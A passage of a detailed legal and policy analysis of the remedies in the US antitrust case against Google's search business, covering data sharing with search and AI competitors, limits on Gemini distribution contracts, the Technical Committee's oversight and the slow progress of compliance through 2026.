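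He also changed the definition of Qualified Competitor. The government's version required a plan to compete "in" the markets for search or search ads, which might have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because people use chatbots for much more than search. His version says "in or with", so an AI company can qualify without building a search engine, as long as it plans to compete with one.

### Innovation and judges as regulators

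Google also argued that data sharing would discourage innovation. Murphy testified that Google would invest less if it had to keep sharing the results, and that competitors would copy it instead of developing their own ideas. The D.C. Circuit had taken this concern seriously in 2004, when it upheld the refusal to order broader disclosures from Microsoft.

Judge Mehta thought Google was exaggerating the risk. Chipty had testified that stronger competitors would push Google to keep improving, and that they would still need to offer something different to attract users. Search advertising provides most of Google's revenue, and the company also needs good search results for its AI products, so he did not believe it could risk cutting back. This reasoning is convincing for the next few years, when competition in AI is likely to stay intense, but less so for the same order in a less competitive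 market.

A related worry was that competitors could use the data to copy Google's rankings. James Allan, a computer scientist who testified for Google, said that a company could train a language model on the data to mimic the rankings. But he did not claim that the copy would be as good as Google, and he accepted that reproducing the whole search system would be "a long slog". Judge Mehta contrasted this with the disclosures the court had refused to order in *New York v. Microsoft*, which would have allowed competitors to clone Windows. He also pointed out that the purpose of the order was to help competitors improve their search engines.

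The last general objection was that judges make poor regulators. Judge Mehta largely agreed. He wrote that he had no expertise in search or AI and that predicting the future was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte". He limited how often Google must share data, avoided setting commercial prices himself, and left many technical questions to the Technical Committee, an arrangement the D.C. Circuit had accepted in the Microsoft case. This keeps him out of daily business decisions, but it leaves the parties to settle much of the remedy after the judgment, often by bringing disputes back to him.

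### What each side says on appeal

According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026), Google's main complaint about the data and syndication orders is that Judge Mehta made no findings "at any stage" about how much of its position came from the contracts and how much from lawful advantages. This is only partly true. Mehta never quantified the split, but he discussed the lawful causes at length and concluded that the evidence supported a strong inference of causation. The outcome of the appeal will depend on whether that reasoning is enough to justify sharing data.

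Google calls the judgment's treatment of AI "pure prospective regulatory policymaking". It says that generative AI products did not exist during the conduct the government challenged, and that the judge described the AI market as highly competitive. It also cites his finding that OpenAI reported a market share of about 85%. It argues that the Microsoft courts helped only products that resembled the middleware in that case, and that nobody has found that Google blocked AI products that could have helped other search engines compete.

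The claim about timing is weaker than it looks, because some of Google's contracts with Android partners limited those partners' ability to preinstall or promote competing AI assistants. Google waived those terms only weeks before the remedies trial in 2025. The point about competition is a stronger objection to protecting the AI market than to reviving competition in search, because Judge Mehta hoped that a thriving group of AI companies would challenge Google's search engine.

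The notice *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) summarizes a brief that the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, filed in support of Google. The group argues that the court imposed duties to deal with competitors without evidence that sharing would fix any specific violation, extended those duties to AI markets that no court had examined, and gave itself a continuing supervisory role.

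The Justice Department and the states want the D.C. Circuit to have Judge Mehta consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Their cross-appeal concerns default payments and would not extend the data order. Revenue is also a fruit of the violation, but Judge Mehta refused to ban the payments because a ban would harm companies such as Mozilla, and because the presence of well-funded AI companies gave him some hope that Google would not outbid everyone.

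Some of the government's supporters reject that hope. A bipartisan brief disputes his view that generative AI might transform competition in search, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, goes further, arguing in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that Google is using the profits, data and infrastructure from its search monopoly to dominate generative AI. It also says Google pays "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung phones. The group wants the court to keep the data order, ban default payments for both search and AI, and force a sale of Chrome.

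Gemini's growth since the trial does not prove that search data caused it. The D.C. Circuit will normally review the remedy on the evidence Judge Mehta had in 2025. The newer evidence could matter more if the case returns to him, because he has said he is prepared to reconsider a payment ban if competition does not recover.

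## What the Justice Department asked for and what the court ordered

The Justice Department and the states asked for much more than they got. They considered asking the court to make Google stop using some of its own data and sell its investments in AI companies, but dropped both ideas before the trial. Judge Mehta refused several of the remaining requests. The final judgment makes Google share some data and limits its contracts, including those for Gemini, but it doesn't restrict how Google uses its search data in its own products.

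### From framework to final judgment

Judge Mehta told the plaintiffs to begin with a general outline of possible remedies, which they filed on 8 October 2024. One of their ideas was to bar Google from using or keeping data that, for privacy reasons, it could not share with competitors. Under an ordinary sharing order, Google could withhold sensitive records and keep using them to improve its search engine. The ban would have removed that benefit and any temptation to exaggerate privacy risks. But Google's users would probably have had worse results, because Google would have lost useful data without any competitor gaining it.

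The plaintiffs filed their first full proposal on 20 November 2024. It would have made Google sell its AI investments. (Google has invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot.) Google responded with its own proposal a month later.

In March 2025 the plaintiffs revised their proposal, which now asked only for advance notice when Google made new AI investments. Judge Mehta ruled on this version. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists its remedies as nine kinds of behavioural remedy, the sale of Chrome and possibly the sale of Android. The list does not include the ban on using data that Google could not share, so the judge did not have to decide whether a court could order one.

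Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in September 2025, but the two sides could not agree on what the ruling meant and submitted competing drafts of the judgment. Each side claimed that he had already adopted its wording. He replied that he had adopted any proposed remedy only "as a general concept", and he settled the text himself in December.

The table lists the requests that matter most for data and AI.

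| Request | Purpose | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the user-side data behind GLUE and RankEmbed | Narrow Google's lead in queries and clicks | Yes | The default contracts helped Google collect this data |
| Share user-side data used to train AI models | Keep Google's lead in search from becoming a lead in AI | No | Little evidence of what Google used or that its AI was better as a result |
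| Share search index data and related ranking signals | Help competitors build their own indexes | In part | Some signals came mostly from Google's engineering, and others had an unclear link to user data |
| Share ads data | Help competitors earn more from search ads | No | Too broad, with little evidence that it would increase competition |
| Stop using or keeping data that Google cannot share for privacy reasons | Deny Google an advantage from data that competitors cannot get | Absent from the March 2025 proposal | No ruling |
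| Let publishers keep their content out of AI training | Let publishers appear in search without supplying Google's AI | No | No publisher testified, and the violation did not involve publishers |
| Sell AI investments (later, give notice of new ones) | Keep Google from weakening competition through deals | No | The violation did not involve acquisitions |
| Stop favouring Google's own AI products | Keep Google from replacing its contracts with product design | No | Not part of the violation, and common among AI companies |
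| End exclusive and tied deals for Gemini | Keep Google from repeating its search contracts | Yes, but Google can still pay for placement | The same type of conduct as the violation |

### How a search monopoly might spread to AI

The government argued that the remedies should cover AI because of what it predicted Google would do. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025), the plaintiffs wrote that generative AI should "rise or fall outside the shadow of Google's search monopoly". They feared that Google would pay phone manufacturers to favour Gemini, as it had paid them to favour its search engine. They also feared that Google could ground Gemini in a better search index than its competitors had, outbid them for publishers' content, and buy stakes in companies that might challenge it.

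Google's search engine lets it put a new AI product, such as AI Overviews, in front of a very large audience without having to attract that audience first. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites an exhibit showing that in December 2024 AI Overviews handled almost thirty times as many searches as Perplexity, a company whose chatbot answers questions from web sources. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that AI Overviews also handled far more searches than ChatGPT because of Google's distribution. These numbers are weak evidence of which product people prefer, because many people who see an overview did not ask for one.

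Google answered that AI was already competitive, and it had good evidence. An OpenAI estimate from December 2024 put its own share of the US market at 85%, Gemini's at 7% and Claude's at 3%. Lorin Hitt, an expert witness for Google, testified that newcomers such as DeepSeek and Grok had reached the top ten AI models within months. Funding was also plentiful. OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion, and Perplexity's valuation had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. Turley himself agreed that the market was very competitive.

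The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that AI was highly competitive. That doesn't fully address the government's concern about what Google might do next. Google's search monopoly had not stopped ChatGPT from growing, but Google had only recently begun to sign distribution deals for Gemini.

Judge Mehta let the AI companies apply for Google's search data partly because they were strong. But their strength also gave him little reason to restrict Google in a market where it faced so much competition.

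### What the AI companies said they needed

Turley said OpenAI's goal was to answer 80% of ChatGPT's searches from its own index, and he testified that data from Google's index would help OpenAI build it faster. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem", in which a company with enough money can build an index for the first 80% of queries fairly quickly but struggles with the remaining 20%. Those are long-tail queries, for which the best source may be an obscure page that OpenAI has never found.

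Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo also wanted the index data. He said Google's spam scores would immediately help his company decide which sites to crawl first. Brian Provost of Yahoo said any additional user data would help Yahoo build better products.

All three worked for companies that hoped to receive the data. Eddy Cue of Apple did not share that interest, and he was a witness for Google, which pays Apple billions of dollars a year. Cue, who saw AI companies as possible challengers for the Safari default, testified that their language models were already good enough and that only the size of their search indexes held them back. His testimony was probably the best evidence for sharing index data with AI companies.

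Perplexity's complaints were mainly about distribution. It builds on models that others trained, including Meta's and DeepSeek's, so it can offer a chatbot without paying to train a model from scratch, but it still has to reach users. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, had compared Google to a "mob boss" in a social media post about its dealings with phone manufacturers and carriers. He testified that these companies feared losing their share of Google's revenue if they did something it disliked.

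Some evidence supported this. Motorola had worried about retaliation if it made a deal with Microsoft, and AT&T had worried that offering Perplexity as an alternative assistant might breach its contract with Google. But the plaintiffs could not point to a case in which Google had retaliated. Judge Mehta gave Shevelenko's description little weight and refused to include a general ban on retaliation, which he also considered too vague to enforce.

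### The data that Google must share

Judge Mehta granted almost all of the plaintiffs' request for the user-side data behind GLUE and RankEmbed. The plaintiffs had already narrowed the request, for instance by leaving out the terms that Google's software identifies as most important in a query. The remaining data were raw records of queries and clicks, which he called the "bread and butter" of Google's advantage in scale.

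The third set of user-side data the plaintiffs requested was the data Google used to train AI models for its search engine or for any AI product that people could use to reach Search. This request clearly covered AI Overviews. The plaintiffs counted the Gemini app too, because their proposal covered any AI product that could retrieve and display information from a search engine, including links to websites, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said only that the request "arguably" extended to Gemini.

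This third request failed mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown that search data made Google's AI products better than its competitors'. Judge Mehta wrote that even if Google did use some search data to train these models, requiring it to share the data was not justified as a way to promote competition. More detail about the training data would therefore not have been enough.

The request for index data covered more than a list of the pages in Google's index and their addresses. The plaintiffs also wanted every ranking signal that Google derived "in any part" from user-side data. A signal is a measurement that helps Google rank a page, and Google combines simple signals into more complex ones, in a structure Judge Mehta compared to a pyramid. If any signal at the base came from user data, Google would have had to hand over every signal built on it, including those that were mainly the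 work of its engineers.

The judge therefore left out the two most valuable signals, quality and popularity. Google bases its quality score largely on the page itself and the links that point to it, so user data plays only a small part. Two exhibits suggested that Google calculates the popularity signal partly from people's visits to pages in Chrome, but the plaintiffs offered no testimony about this, and the judge would not order Google to share the signal on such uncertain evidence.

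Google still has to provide basic information about each page, such as its address, when Google first found and last crawled it, whether it duplicates another page, and how likely it is to be spam. Competitors must collect the pages themselves. Google had agreed to give Yahoo Japan comparable data in 2010, which made it harder to argue that the order would expose its most important secrets.

Judge Mehta also excluded information that Google gets through commercial partnerships, such as sports scores and posts from social networks, because the plaintiffs had not shown that competitors were unable to buy the same material. Microsoft had hundreds of such partnerships, and Turley had testified that OpenAI had deals with some publishers. An AI developer could make the same argument about training data it had licensed, as long as the seller was also willing to deal with the developer's competitors.

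The request for ads data had even less support. It covered the data behind "AdBrain models", but no witness explained what these were. It also covered advertisers' own information, such as whether someone bought a product after seeing an ad. Advertisers consider this highly sensitive, and Google promises not to share it without their consent.

It was also unclear whether sharing ads data would help anyone compete. Advertisers spend about 90% of their search budgets on Google and 10% on Bing, which is close to each company's share of searches. Judge Mehta concluded that advertisers follow users, so a competitor would have to attract more searches before better ads could make much difference. The plaintiffs had not asked Microsoft, the only other company in the market for search text ads, whether the data would help it.

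### How Google can distribute Gemini

By the time of the remedies trial, Google was paying phone manufacturers to distribute Gemini. Its largest known deal, with Samsung, took effect in January 2025. To receive payment for a phone, Samsung must preinstall the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that opens when someone holds down the side button or says the wake phrase. Google pays Samsung a monthly sum, a fee for each phone activated, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. The public version of the ruling omits the amounts.

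In their post-trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice and the states argued that Google's Gemini deals followed "a similar playbook" to the search contracts. The comparison is only partly right. Google was again paying for default placement, but Samsung could offer other AI services on the same phones, assign them other buttons or wake phrases, and leave the deal each year.

Some of Google's other contracts were more restrictive. In the second half of 2024, Google gave Motorola money to promote Google's services, including Gemini, and did not allow Motorola to spend that money on marketing competing assistants. Just before the trial, Google waived limits on competing assistants in its contracts with Motorola, AT&T and Verizon.

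The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia imposed four rules on Gemini contracts, which also apply to Search, Chrome and Google Assistant:

- Google cannot require a manufacturer to distribute Gemini in order to license the Play Store or any other Google app.
- It cannot make payment for placing one of these products depend on placing another. A manufacturer can take Google's money for Search and still choose ChatGPT as its assistant.
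- It cannot make a share of its revenue depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than one year.
- It cannot stop a partner from distributing a competing AI product, browser or search engine at the same time.

Google can still pay for the best positions, because Judge Mehta refused to ban payments. An AI company can compete for them, but it may have to outbid Google. Perplexity's deal with Motorola shows what a smaller company might get. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users cannot open it with a wake phrase. Under a separate contract, Google had paid for Gemini to appear on the home screen of four Motorola models.

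### What Google can do with its own data and products

The publisher request came closest to limiting the data that Google could use for AI. Google already offers a control, Google-Extended, that lets a website keep its content out of the training of Google's foundation models. It also stops Google from using the site to ground the Gemini app and the answers it sells to cloud customers. But it does not stop Google from fine-tuning its search models on the site's content or showing that content in AI Overviews. A publisher can prevent those uses only by blocking Google's crawler entirely, which could remove its site from search results. Few publishers can risk that, because they depend on Google for visitors.

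The plaintiffs wanted publishers to be able to choose which Google products could use their content, so that a newspaper could let Google list its articles in search results but not train a language model on them. Judge Mehta acknowledged that AI was creating new problems for publishers, but he denied the request, noting that no publisher had testified at the trial. He also held that the request was outside the case, because Google had broken the law through its contracts with companies that distribute search engines, not through its treatment of websites. He didn't decide whether publishers should have this right, and a case about how a company acquires its training data could turn out differently.

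In its second request concerning publishers, the Justice Department asked the court to ban exclusive content deals and contracts that guarantee Google terms at least as good as any competitor's. Turley testified that Google could pay publishers far more than OpenAI could and that Google had secured such guarantees. But he did not identify any exclusive deal, and Hitt testified that "everybody's working with everybody else". Judge Mehta found no factual basis for a ban.

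The plaintiffs had also narrowed their request about AI investments by the time it reached Judge Mehta. Google would have had to give them 30 days' notice before buying any interest in, or starting a partnership with, a search competitor or a company with a generative AI product. US merger law already requires notice of large deals, generally those above $126.4 million in 2025, so the plaintiffs would mainly have learned about smaller ones. They wanted a chance to intervene before a deal undermined the judgment. Judge Mehta refused the request because he had not found that Google broke the law through any acquisition or joint venture. The court in *New York v. Microsoft* had rejected a broader version of the same requirement.

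Finally, the plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from using Android, Chrome and its other products to favour its own search and AI services. Among other things, they suspected that AICore, Android software that helps Google's smallest Gemini model run on a phone, would keep competing models from using the phone's specialised AI chips, but the evidence showed that it did not. They also objected to Google building Gemini into Chrome. Judge Mehta did not want to prevent Google from doing what its competitors were doing. He pointed out that Meta offers its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, Microsoft puts Copilot in Edge, and xAI puts Grok in X.

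None of the remedies Judge Mehta granted limits how Google uses its own data. Google can keep its search logs, improve its rankings with them and train future versions of Gemini on them. If Google began to train Gemini on far more search data than it does now, the judgment would not automatically give competitors a right to that data, because the only user-side data Google must share is the data used for GLUE and RankEmbed. The plaintiffs would have to ask him to change the judgment, and they would need better evidence than before of how the data helped Gemini.

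## How the data-sharing order works and who supervises it

To get Google's data, a company such as OpenAI or DuckDuckGo must first become a Qualified Competitor, then sign licences that limit what it can do with the data and search results. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from the Technical Committee. They also choose the privacy protections that Google must apply before it releases any user records. In the first eight months after the judgment, most of the visible work went into setting up the committee.

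### Who can qualify

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) defines a competitor broadly as any company that offers, or might start to offer, a general search engine, search text ads or a GenAI Product in the United States. DuckDuckGo fits as a search engine and OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT. Google had objected that the plaintiffs' definitions would make far more companies eligible than the plaintiffs had previously sought. Judge Mehta preferred the plaintiffs' version of this term because it was simpler. He had deliberately included AI companies, and Google's qualifications might have excluded some of them.

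To become a Qualified Competitor, a company must also:

- meet data security standards that the Technical Committee recommends and the plaintiffs approve;
- agree to regular security and privacy audits by the committee;
- show the plaintiffs a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search text ads;
- pose no risk to US national security.

The judgment has no test for what counts as a national security risk. A Chinese company such as DeepSeek could meet the definition of a competitor and still fail this condition. Google wanted the court to rule on security standards, national security and competition plans, but Judge Mehta left enforcement to the plaintiffs. The federal government therefore has a lot of discretion over which AI companies get the data. Google can object to a certification in court, but a company that the plaintiffs reject has no right to challenge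 that decision, because the judgment only allows outsiders to submit complaints about Google.

Certification lasts a year, after which the company must show again that it meets the conditions. Google asked for this rule, warning that a company could drop its plans to compete once it had the data, or just put its own name on Google's results. The plaintiffs called yearly recertification "unnecessary red tape" and proposed audits instead. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Google, reasoning that an audit finds misuse after it has happened, when users' data may already have leaked. He added that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble getting recertified.

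The competition plan is the most sensitive part of an application because it may describe products that the applicant has not launched. In the U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 20 May, Google asked for its outside lawyers to see each plan automatically so they could decide whether to object. The group of states led by Colorado wanted to keep the plans from everyone connected with Google, including those lawyers, and to have the judge read a plan privately if a dispute required it.

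Judge Mehta chose the federal government's compromise in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May. Under it, Google can see the material supporting a certification only if it believes in good faith that it needs the material to decide whether to object. The judge expected some applicants to be so obviously genuine that Google would not need to see their plans. An unknown start-up has less protection and must accept some risk that lawyers for Google, its largest competitor, will read its strategy.

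### What the licence allows

A Qualified Competitor can use Google's data only to serve people through a general search engine, search text ads or a GenAI Product. It cannot share or sell the datasets unless the committee or the court agrees.

This clearly lets OpenAI use the data to improve web search inside ChatGPT. Whether OpenAI could train ChatGPT's underlying language model on it is less clear. The restriction applies to the purpose rather than the technique, and a model that answers ChatGPT users' questions seems to fit the purpose. But OpenAI also sells its models to software developers, who use them for many things other than search, and it cannot easily confine what a model learns from the data to one product.

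The plaintiffs and the committee could settle this in the licence template, which they must draft with Google's input and submit to the court. They could also decide what a company that loses its certification must do with the data and any system it has trained on the data, since the judgment has no rule about that.

Google must supply the data at marginal cost, which the judgment defines as the direct cost of producing one more unit. OpenAI would pay for the work of preparing and sending its copy, but not for what Google has spent on crawling the web or attracting users. The definition is harder to apply to the privacy technology, which Google has to build once for everybody. Google could argue that building it is part of the cost of supplying the data, and a competitor could reply that producing one more copy doesn't add to that cost.

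### What a competitor receives

| What Google supplies | Main terms | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Index data: an identifier and address for each page, its duplicates, when Google first saw it and last crawled it, a spam score and a device-type flag | Marginal cost, within 30 days of certification | Find pages it has missed and decide which ones to collect first |
| User-side data behind GLUE | Marginal cost, at least two releases | Learn which results people choose for a given query |
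| User-side data behind RankEmbed | Marginal cost, at least two releases | Train a ranking model that copes better with rare queries |
| Search results | Five-year licence, capped at 40% of the competitor's US queries in the first year | Answer queries that its own index handles badly |
| Search text ads | Five-year licence with no cap | Earn money before it has many advertisers of its own |

The list of addresses may be the most valuable part of the index data for a company like OpenAI, which still has to find obscure pages and collect them itself. The judgment sets a deadline for delivering the index data but no schedule for updating it. The lack of a schedule matters much more for news than for a local history site that changes once a year.

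The user-side data has tighter limits. The judgment defines it as data from users in the United States, although Google also learns from clicks in the rest of the world. Google has to release the data only twice in six years, unless the court orders more. Such infrequent releases would not help a search engine work out what people mean this week by an ambiguous query. They would be more useful for training a model like RankEmbed, which learns general, slower-changing relationships between queries and pages.

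Google will also alter the data to protect people's privacy before releasing it, which could remove many of the rare queries that competitors most need. The judgment partly addresses this by requiring the court to consider how useful the altered data still is when deciding how many releases to require. Google must also describe what each dataset contains, how it took the sample and which privacy techniques it used. But the plaintiffs can limit that description if more detail would make the privacy protection easier to undo, so a competitor may not know exactly how the data differs from the original.

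Several things stay with Google:

- its algorithms, its language models after post-training, and its ranking signals, apart from the spam score;
- its copies of the web pages in the index;
- its specialised indexes of videos, images and other material that it did not crawl from the web;
- records of users outside the United States;
- the data it uses to train its AI products, unless that data also goes into GLUE or RankEmbed.

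A competitor therefore has to design its own ranking system before the click data is very useful. Microsoft and OpenAI have the engineers to do that, but a small search company may gain more from Google's finished results.

### Borrowing Google's results

Under the search syndication licence, a competitor sends Google a query and immediately receives the ranked links that Google would show on a computer or a phone. The competitor also gets features such as spelling corrections, maps, images and knowledge panels, but only to the extent that Google already supplies them to other syndication customers. Google can charge a commercial price, but its financial terms must be as good as those it offers anyone else.

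The competitor chooses which queries to send to Google, so it can answer the easy ones from its own index and save its allowance for the rest. The first-year cap is generous enough that Neeva, a search start-up that closed, could have answered 60% of queries from its own index and sent Google all the others. The cap then falls over five years, at a pace the court will set, because the judge wants competitors to become independent. Google cannot let a competitor exceed the cap, even if Google wants the business.

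These terms suit a search engine better than a chatbot. Google has to answer only queries from human users in the United States, and it does not have to answer "synthetic queries", a term the judgment does not define. A DuckDuckGo user types the search query directly, but when someone asks ChatGPT a question, the model usually writes the query itself and may write several. If these count as synthetic, the licence would be nearly useless to the AI companies that Judge Mehta wanted to include. A more sensible reading is that the exclusion covers queries that don't come from a user's question, such as those a company might send in bulk to copy Google's rankings.

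The cap is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because many messages to ChatGPT, such as a request to rewrite an email, need no web search. The court has yet to decide how to measure usage, and for an AI company that choice could matter more than the percentage. If every message counts as a query, 40% of the total might cover all of ChatGPT's searches, but if only searches count, OpenAI would have to answer most of them without Google from the start.

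Google can also apply its usual restrictions on scraping or indexing the results. A competitor can show the results to its users but probably cannot collect them to build its own index. It also cannot pass them on to another company's users, which may rule out searches by apps that outside developers build on OpenAI's models.

The judgment also bars Google from using competitors' queries for its own products beyond the most limited use that its current syndication contracts allow. But Google may use data from syndicated ads to improve its advertising systems, as it does with other customers' data, so a competitor that relies on Google's ads also helps Google sell ads.

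The rules for search results and ads also differ when Google believes a competitor has broken its licence. With search results, Google can act at once, provided it notifies the Technical Committee at the same time, so a chatbot that depended on those results could lose them before anyone had reviewed the decision. With ads, Google must give notice beforehand so that the plaintiffs can object, and an objection that reaches the court delays any action for at least two weeks.

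### The Technical Committee

The Justice Department, Colorado's group of states and Google each choose one member of the committee, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. The Justice Department's choice is the chair. Members must have expertise in some combination of fields such as software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics and data security. Unless the court makes an exception, they cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining the committee, and they cannot work for one in the year after leaving it.

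Google pays for the committee but does not control its budget. If Google fails to pay promptly, it violates the judgment. If it thinks a bill is unreasonable, it must prove that to the court and put the disputed money in escrow in the meantime.

The committee has far more access to Google than any competitor does. It can interview employees, copy documents, enter buildings, and examine Google's systems, source code and algorithms. It can therefore check, for example, whether the data Google hands over matches the data GLUE uses. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a blueprint from the Knight-Georgetown Institute research centre, argues that the remedies will need technical expertise and strong monitoring to stay effective.

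Members report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. If they suspect Google is violating the judgment or trying to get around it, they must tell the plaintiffs immediately. They cannot make public statements about their work, so outsiders will mostly learn of problems through court filings.

Despite its access, the committee mainly gives advice. The plaintiffs choose the privacy safeguards, approve the security standards and certify competitors. The court decides how many times Google must release user-side data and how quickly the syndication cap falls. Google can object to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires, and the judge must then hear the objection.

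The committee's recommendations go to the court through the plaintiffs, and Google may want to see the information behind them before it responds. In May, Google asked for everything the committee had "considered", while the plaintiffs offered only the information the committee had relied on for the important parts of a recommendation. Suppose a small search engine tells the committee that the cap should fall slowly, but the committee bases its recommendation entirely on its own tests. Under the plaintiffs' proposal, Google would not see the small company's submission.

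Google argued that the narrower rule denied it due process, since the recommendations concern valuable property. The plaintiffs answered that some companies were already worried that Google would learn they had spoken to the committee at all. Judge Mehta sided with the plaintiffs because he thought automatic access would make companies reluctant to talk to the committee, which can hardly judge what competitors need without hearing from them. Google would still receive each recommendation and the reasons for it, and it could ask for more.

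Google did better in June on a related point. Chris May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that the judge thought Google deserved more information about the committee itself. The judge also predicted that the parties could resolve future disputes "very quickly", but their record so far gives little reason to expect that.

### What happened in 2026

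The table compares the judgment's main deadlines with the progress that the court filings record.

| Deadline | What is due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2026 | Google names a compliance officer | The plaintiffs rejected Google's first choice and approved another on 26 March |
| 3 February 2026 | The judgment takes effect and the committee has five members | The contract rules took effect, but the committee had only three members |
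| 4 April 2026 | Templates for the syndication licences | The court moved the deadline to 60 days after it appointed the last two members |
| 4 May 2026 | The plaintiffs' first status report | Filed on time |
| 3 August 2026 | Template for the data licence | The plaintiffs still gave this date in May |
| 30 days after a company's certification | Index data for that company | The plaintiffs expected access to begin in late autumn 2026 at the earliest |
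| Up to six months after the plaintiffs choose privacy safeguards | A working system for releasing user-side data | The plaintiffs had not chosen the safeguards by early May |
| February 2032 | The judgment expires | Plaintiffs can sue over earlier violations for four more years |

Judge Mehta appointed the first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on 21 January, as MLex (2026) reported. They did not start work until 30 March, because the parties spent more than two months negotiating their contracts. According to PYMNTS, the plaintiffs wanted full-time members with salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like the expert witnesses in the case.

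According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the committee's three members spent their first five weeks setting up a legal entity, hiring people to handle its accounts and staffing, creating a secure computer system and looking for two more members. The judgment had allowed only 60 days to appoint the whole committee.

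The plaintiffs' report suggests Google was slow in some areas and prompt in others. On 2 April, the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request for Google's advice on data security and an interview with an employee who understood the subject. A month later, Google had provided neither. The two sides also had not agreed on how the committee would examine source code, since Google had sent its first draft only in mid-April. But when the committee demanded Google's existing syndication contracts on 27 April, Google began sending documents within four days.

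The committee's last two members are Dirk Bergemann, a professor at Yale, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive at Axiom, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. Even with the committee full, the parties were still working out basic terms of employment. The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (14 August 2026) covers whether the committee's staff can be made to testify in court, whether Google must cover their legal liabilities, and where they can work afterwards.

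The employment restrictions make it harder for the committee to recruit qualified people. They apply to staff as well as members, and the definition of a competitor includes companies with a GenAI Product. The parties have proposed a list of eleven companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity. An engineer who spent two years checking Google's data could not work for most of the leading AI companies for another year, unless the judge made an exception. The committee also cannot hire anyone who has worked for one of the listed companies in the past six months. A body that supervised an AI developer would have the same trouble recruiting, because the people who best understand such a company's data mostly work for its competitors.

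The August filing names no company as certified, although the plaintiffs had written in May that potential applicants were already asking how to apply. Google had delivered no data by late May, and competitors are unlikely to receive user-side data before 2027 because of the steps that remain. Even if the plaintiffs had chosen the privacy safeguards on the day of the August filing, Google would have had until mid-February to implement them. Index data and search results do not depend on those safeguards and could arrive earlier, but Google must first get its 45 days' notice, which gives it time to ask again for a stay.

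In October the argument moved to the content of the remedies, when Google complained that the plaintiffs' proposals went beyond the judge's order, according to Law360. The judgment made such a dispute likely because it left many important terms for the plaintiffs to propose later. Google can challenge each proposal, and it keeps the data to itself while the argument continues. The plaintiffs also have an incentive to ask for more than they expect to get.

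The rules on contracts took much less time. They applied from 3 February, and on 27 February Google's lawyers told the plaintiffs that the company had done everything needed to comply. The plaintiffs have since obtained one of Google's recent agreements to check compliance themselves. The data order takes longer because it needs an application process, security standards, licences, privacy technology and a committee with its own staff, while a ban on certain contract terms needs lawyers to read contracts. Judge Mehta set the judgment's term at six years partly because he thought it would take one year to establish the committee and its procedures.

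### What happened with Microsoft's protocols

Microsoft's experience suggests that one year may be optimistic. The 2002 judgment required Microsoft to document its communications protocols well enough for other companies to build compatible products. Its early documentation was so incomplete and hard to use that the company began rewriting it in 2006, using hundreds of employees and contractors.

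The judgment was due to expire in November 2007. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended it, mainly because companies still did not have complete and accurate documentation after more than five years. It ended in May 2011. By then Microsoft had put the documentation online for free, and a few dozen companies had taken licences, including makers of storage and networking equipment. Some of them built useful products, but the programme did not produce a serious competitor to Windows on personal computers.

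Google's task is easier than Microsoft's in one way, because Google already keeps its index and click records in a form its own systems can read, whereas Microsoft had to document how its software behaved in enough detail for a stranger to reproduce it. Protecting privacy is harder for Google, because Microsoft's protocols contained no personal information. Google's competitors also need recent data, while a protocol stays useful for as long as people run the software that depends on it.

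A delay as long as Microsoft's would leave competitors with usable data only in the last year of the judgment. Judge Mehta can modify the judgment, as Judge Kollar-Kotelly did in the Microsoft case. The plaintiffs can also ask for at least four more years if they have evidence that Google violated it. If the delay came from honest disagreements over privacy and licence terms, the plaintiffs would have to persuade him to extend the judgment without evidence of a violation.

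## Protecting privacy without making shared data useless

By early May 2026 the plaintiffs in the US case had not chosen privacy safeguards for Google's user-side data. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gave Google detailed instructions for anonymising very similar data, its European search records, before sharing them with competitors, including some AI chatbots.

This is difficult because the searches that competitors most need are often the ones that reveal most about the person who made them.

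### Why search logs identify people

Removing names from a search log does not make it anonymous if each person's searches stay together. Thousands of people might look up a particular village, illness or profession, but perhaps only one person looks up all three. In 2006 AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs, and journalists identified some users by reading their searches in sequence.

Someone can also identify people in a log by matching it against another dataset. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* describes how researchers used the dates of public ratings on the website IMDb to identify people in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released. Exact search times would create the same risk for anyone whose activity another company had also logged.

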